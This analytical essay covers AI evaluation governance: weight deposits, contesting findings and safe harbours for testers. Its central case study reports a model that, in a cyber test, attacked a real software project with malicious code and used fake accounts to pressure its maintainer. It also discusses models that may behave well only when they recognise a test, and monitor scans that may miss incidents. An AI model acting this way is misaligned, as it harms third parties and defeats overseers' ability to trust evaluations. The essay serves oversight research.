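At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storing three copies of the weights would cost $1,440 a year, or $14,400 over ten years. If the developer deposited 20 checkpoints a year, each year's deposits would add about $29,000 to the annual bill, which is trivial for a company that trains such models.

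Running Kestrel again is much more expensive than storing it. An H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them, and a practical set-up might use 32. At an assumed $3 an hour for each processor, a five-day test would cost about $11,500, almost as much as storing the three copies for ten years. Engineers' time would probably cost even more. If whoever requests a rerun had to pay for it, only rich critics could afford one, so a levy on developers would be fairer. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its act.

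The strongest objection to depositing weights is that they could be stolen. Two terabytes of weights would fit on a pocket-sized drive and take under four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. The thief would have a working frontier model without any of its safeguards. A host that held many companies' models would be an especially attractive target.

Encrypting the deposit helps if no single person can decrypt it. The parties can divide the key among the developer, the evaluator and the host so that any two can recover it. Suppose each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of losing its share to a thief. Over ten years, a thief would have almost a 10 per cent chance of getting a key that one party held alone, but only a 2.6 per cent chance of getting two of the three shares. The thief would also need the encrypted file. Dividing the key also means that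 the evaluator and the host could open the deposit if the developer refused or went bankrupt.

But 2.6 per cent may still be too much for a model that could help somebody build a weapon. In that case, the weights could stay with the developer. At the deposit, the host would supervise the calculation of 40 hashes of the weights, each with a different secret random number added to the file. Every three months for ten years, the host would send the developer one of those numbers and ask for the matching hash. The developer could answer only if it still had the complete file. This method creates no new copy to steal. It wouldn't stop the developer from deleting the weights, but the public would know within three months.

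**Obsolete hardware.** By 2036, there may be no working H100s left, and the software that ran Kestrel may not work on their replacements. But old programs often run on new machines with some effort, and a slow copy is good enough for an examination. The deposit should contain the complete software environment and a few hundred of Kestrel's answers to harmless prompts. An examiner could then use Gao and colleagues' statistical test to compare the restored model's answers with the saved ones. The host should also practise restoring the model every year or two, while people who remember how it worked are still available.

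Test questions leaked from the deposit could spoil the test for later models. The evaluator can encrypt the questions separately, release them only to examiners who need them, and publish the harmless ones when it retires the test. Uchibeke's dataset includes a canary string, a distinctive piece of text. If a model later reproduces the string, the model's training data probably included the dataset. A canary can't prevent a leak, and a company could filter it out, but it is easy to add.

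All the items except the weights come to about 59 gigabytes, less than 3 per cent of the total, and three copies would cost about $40 a year to store. An examiner could use them to recount the successes, look for cheating, test another scoring rule and see whether the token limit cut off promising attempts. Without the weights, the examiner couldn't run the model with more tokens or different instructions, which is a serious gap when the finding is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Even so, developers and evaluators should start with these deposits now, because they are cheap and don't require an agreement about the weights.

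### A model deposit list

The list assumes an independent host and a developer that keeps its own weights.

| Item | Where it stays | Who may see it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of every deposited file, with the date | Public log | Everyone, from the day of the deposit |
| Description of the tested system, including the checkpoint, safeguards, tools and token budget | Host | Everyone, once the developer releases the model or the secrecy ends |
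| Weights, filters and the software that runs them | Developer, with quarterly checks by the host | Approved examiners, inside a secure facility, after an incident or in a dispute that other evidence can't settle |
| Several hundred answers to harmless prompts | Host | Any examiner who has to identify a restored or released model |
| Harness, with its complete software environment | Host | Approved examiners |
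| Questions and answer keys | Evaluator and host, separately encrypted | Approved examiners; everyone when the evaluator retires the test, except for dangerous items |
| Transcripts of all runs, including those the evaluator discarded | Evaluator and host | Approved examiners after an incident or a specific objection; a wider group on the agreed date |
| Result for each question, with its grouping and any judge's verdict | Host | Everyone, with the questions replaced by numbers |
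| Scoring code, judge's instructions and analysis plan | Host | Everyone, unless they reveal dangerous content |
| Agreement between the parties and a list of redactions | Host | Everyone, when the evaluator publishes its report |
| Record of a trial rerun by somebody other than the depositor | Host | Everyone, before the deposit closes |
| Requests for access, refusals and examiners' statements | Public log | Everyone, as they occur |

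## Contesting a finding

Hardly anyone who disputes a published finding can make the evaluator or developer reply. A developer that disputes a result has the model and has usually seen a draft. A second evaluator may be able to get the transcripts. An outsider normally has only the published report and the released model, so their objection has to be much more precise to have any effect.

### The Mythos 5 incident

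In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. When permitted methods failed, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The code was never accepted, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

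The institute found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among Mythos 5's 43, or 21 per cent. The remaining affected run was therefore one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models took no out-of-scope actions in 44 runs, though by the rule of three their true rate could be as high as 7 per cent.

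Outsiders first objected to the test itself. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute's admission that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Anthropic's first public statement, in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely.

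Some of the challenges were also faulty. XenoSpectrum reports that their instructions prohibited access to a network that the intended solution required, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack that network anyway in seven of ten such runs.

Willison's objection explains how a model could reach a real person, and the institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. But the objection doesn't explain why Mythos 5 targeted real people in a fifth of its runs when five other models never did. In August the institute didn't know whether Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it had good reason to believe that, the incident would be much weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

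### Two investigations of the same transcripts

Anthropic and the institute each published an investigation on 23 October. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) began the institute's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by replaying the incident. On a long task, the harness periodically condenses the model's work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Another model simulated the internet's responses, so nothing reached the real internet.

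They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of added evidence, from none to 16 pieces. With all 16 pieces, Mythos 5 still continued its attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (95 per cent interval roughly 3 to 31 per cent).

In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly about the attack. Given about four pieces of evidence, it answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. So the model could recognise the problem when asked, but didn't act on it during the task. Five of the six other models showed a similar gap. The result depends somewhat on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

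The second experiment placed eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated third party.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
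| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's zero rate is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 stopped at practical barriers, and it may go further once it is skilled enough to get past them. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it is hard to tell what it would have done with real ones.

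Anthropic examined the main transcript closely and then the other eight. It called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and rated it about as serious as an earlier incident involving the same model. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 had strayed somewhat less from its task this time, because it tried permitted methods first. Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared, and that newer models behaved this way much less.

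#### Why the newer models did better

Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised an alignment test. The possibility of a test came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, and much more often in those of the later Anthropic models.

Suppose the second explanation is correct, and Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test but otherwise attacks in 60 per cent of runs, as Mythos 5 did. Its overall rate would fall to 0.3 per cent only if it recognised the test in 99.5 per cent of runs. If its written reasoning shows suspicion much less often than that, either training helped or the model recognises tests without writing it down. Evaluators can't rule out the latter by reading transcripts, so neither side has proved its case. The institute's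 caution seems right to me, since a release decision shouldn't depend on the more favourable explanation.

#### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check the reasoning in the institute's report more easily than its numbers. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, give an example of nearly all of them, and explain why each is invalid. Some are plainly bad, such as treating dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, which Mythos 5 did in 12 per cent of its answers although it was 2026. Others are more debatable. Mythos 5 also cited the fact that the maintainer approved changes within about a minute of proposing them, which is common among people who code with AI but could still be weak evidence of a staged account.

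All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which let the model finish its task, and the institute takes this as a sign of "motivated reasoning". But the maintainer was real, so invalid arguments would tend to support the opposite conclusion whatever the model's motives. A stronger test would use a task that the model could complete only if the target were real. If the model's invalid arguments then supported the conclusion that the target was real, the institute's interpretation would be much more convincing.

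Three choices in the method also deserve a second look:

- The replay started when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. XenoSpectrum's account of the investigations says that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun, so the same evidence might have had more effect earlier.
- "Continuing" an attack included preparing one, and a stricter definition could give lower rates.
- Opus 5 played the simulated world in the experiments and classified every model's output, including its own. People, or another company's model, could classify a sample again.

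An outsider can attempt a replication by writing new scenarios and running them on released models with Petri, the open-source tool on which the institute based its simulator. The filters would be on, and the outsider would not see the models' full reasoning. Re-analysis requires the transcripts, which the institute is sharing with METR for an independent review.

### Disputing a government's result

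Anthropic could answer the British institute with evidence of its own. But when CAISI, the American institute, evaluated three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, it could download the weights and needed no agreement with the company. Without one, DeepSeek presumably had no contractual right to comment on a draft.

CAISI compared DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and concluded that they lagged in performance, cost and security. Under a common jailbreak technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.

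Critics called CAISI's evaluation political. The announcement praised the administration's AI policy, and the commerce secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. The critics also argued that weak refusals are a known feature of many open models, and that CAISI had not found a back door or shown that a downloaded copy sends data to China.

These objections mostly don't dispute the measurements, since a model can comply with 94 per cent of harmful requests even if the press release is political. Critics who doubt the figure can rerun the public benchmarks on the same weights, but not the private ones that CAISI also used. To test the complaint about open models, they could run DeepSeek's models and several open-weight models from other countries through the same harness. If all of them complied about as often, CAISI's figure would be correct but would be little evidence of a problem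 specific to DeepSeek. Critics can check CAISI's result more easily than the Mythos 5 investigation because nobody can withdraw the DeepSeek weights.

### Getting an answer

The simplest remedy is to print the developer's objection next to the finding. The US Government Accountability Office routinely publishes an agency's comments on an audit together with its own response. AI evaluators more often revise a draft and tell readers that the changes were minor, so readers learn that the two sides talked but not what they disagreed about. The Mythos 5 investigations were more informative because each organisation published its own explanation for the improvement in newer models.

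If the disagreement is about access or redactions, an evaluator may be able to appeal to someone above the staff it deals with, though an outsider can't. In its pilot at OpenAI, for example, Transluce can appeal to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The published terms don't set a deadline for the committee's answer or require the committee to publish that answer.

#### A second evaluator

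A second evaluator can settle more if it sees the same evidence as the first. METR is due to have the Mythos 5 transcripts and relevant access, which should let it reclassify runs and test the institute's interpretation. METR had much less to work with in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. Reviewers with this little access can find gaps in the argument, but not errors in data they never saw.

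One of Anthropic's own findings shows what fuller access could add. After several other Claude models reached the internet during tests, Anthropic searched a large set of transcripts for similar cases. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

Finding four known cases out of four is weak evidence that the scan would find unknown ones. If its true detection rate were 47 per cent, it would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. A second evaluator could plant 60 realistic transcripts of serious incidents among the real ones. If the scan found all 60, the lower bound on its detection rate would rise from 47 to 95 per cent.

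#### Papers and regulators

Academic papers suit disputes about a method better than disputes about a particular model release, because peer review can take longer than the model stays available. Narayanan and Kapoor used a blog post to respond to the claim that GPT-4 had got worse, while they could still test the same models. A journal or conference paper is worth the wait when many later findings depend on the same benchmark or judge.

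Regulators can require evidence that other critics can only request. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself. A company that builds products on the model can file a reasoned complaint, and the Commission's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a serious risk. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce it. A critic who thinks a system card is misleading can send the attorney general evidence but can't force an investigation.

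Government institutes also depend on developers' goodwill for access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had skipped this step. The July incident may not be the reason, since the US government had at one point asked American companies not to share unreleased models with the institute. But the risk of losing access gives a government institute the same reason to be gentle as a private evaluator has.

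### When the objection comes from inside

Employees often have evidence that outside critics lack, but they take a greater personal risk in sharing it. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had violated its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

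ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the researchers' differing accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

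OpenAI says that an investigation found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge between the two accounts. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could still discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, as the researchers fear.

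SB 53 would protect only some disclosures of this kind. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company can't punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

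An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on that list, even if the company hired it to investigate. The protection also doesn't cover the evaluator's own staff, who don't work for the developer. An employee who believes that a system card gives a wrong interpretation of a test result may have found a serious scientific error but have no evidence of catastrophic danger. That employee would do better to take the concern to the attorney general or an internal investigator first, and to get written permission before discussing it with an evaluator. Companies could remove much of the uncertainty by stating in the evaluation agreement which employees may speak to the evaluator, and about what.

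### A safe harbour for outside testers

Outsiders who test a released model to check a finding also risk having the developer close their accounts or sue them. The most important tests, such as attempts to get past safeguards, often look like misuse and may break the developer's terms of service.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for researchers. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue over good-faith research that follows rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by having a university or another independent body vet the researchers. Software companies have made similar promises to security researchers for years. Without these protections, AI companies can choose their own critics by deciding who gets permission to test.

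Developers reasonably worry that a criminal can claim to be a researcher, and that the criminal's prompts may look the same as a researcher's. They also worry that publishing a working jailbreak could help attackers before the company has fixed the problem. Vetting and a short period of advance notice deal with much of this, though vetting tends to favour people at well-known institutions.

The Mythos 5 incident points to another limit of safe harbours. A developer can promise not to sue a tester, but it can't waive the rights of a stranger whose software project the model attacks. Any safe harbour for tests of agents should therefore require a sealed environment. A safe harbour also wouldn't release anyone from a non-disclosure agreement or give access to a non-public model, so it would help people who check findings on released models but do little for those who made the original finding.

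### Whether companies change course

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, provides the best available evidence on what companies do about outside findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

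Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

A response counted only if the company documented a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed 65 of the 154, or 42 per cent, a majority of the significant findings would have led to a change. Companies had also had little time to make changes in response to findings from the summer of 2026. The study can't count unpublished confidential findings, which might have led to more or fewer changes before release.

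The 86 per cent figure measures how often the public can confirm a response, not the share of findings that companies ignored. It is still a bad result, because a critic who can't tell whether a company fixed a problem doesn't know whether to keep objecting.

Anthropic's response to the summer's incidents included a meaningful concession that falls outside such a definition, because changing a risk rating isn't a mitigation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an in-depth analysis of the British incident and the company's own. The next day, the *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cyber tests.

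### Writing an objection that someone can answer

An evaluator can't do much with a complaint that its test was biased or unrealistic. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is a better example. Anthropic had reported that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The post points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on the model's behaviour, and it recommends what to report, so Anthropic could answer with a few numbers.

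The same approach works for the disagreement about Anthropic's newer models.

1. **Name the claim.** Quote it, say which model and test it concerns, and keep it separate from claims you accept. Here the disputed claim is that better training contributed to the fall from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two rates themselves aren't in dispute.

2. **Name the missing artefact**, and ask for the least sensitive version that would do. In this case it is a table with one row for each of Mythos 5.1's 300 runs, giving the scenario number, whether the model attacked and whether its reasoning mentioned an alignment test. The table would contain nothing dangerous, and a refusal to release it would be hard to justify on security grounds.

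3. **State the rival explanation** and what it predicts. If Mythos 5.1 behaved well only because it recognised the test, it should attack about as often as Mythos 5 whenever it doesn't.

4. **Propose the test that would decide**, and commit to an interpretation before seeing the result. Someone with white-box access could suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and rerun 20 independent scenarios. If the true attack rate were still 60 per cent, there would be only about a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing five attacks or fewer. Five or fewer would therefore count strongly against the rival explanation, and 12 or so would support it. A result in between would suggest that both explanations are partly right. The tester should make the same change to Mythos 5 as a control, in case the intervention itself alters how often a model attacks.

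5. **Send it to someone who can act.** The institute has the run records, while Anthropic has the model's internals, so the request for the table should go to the first and the proposed test to the second. Give both a date for a reply, and publish the objection with any answer they send.
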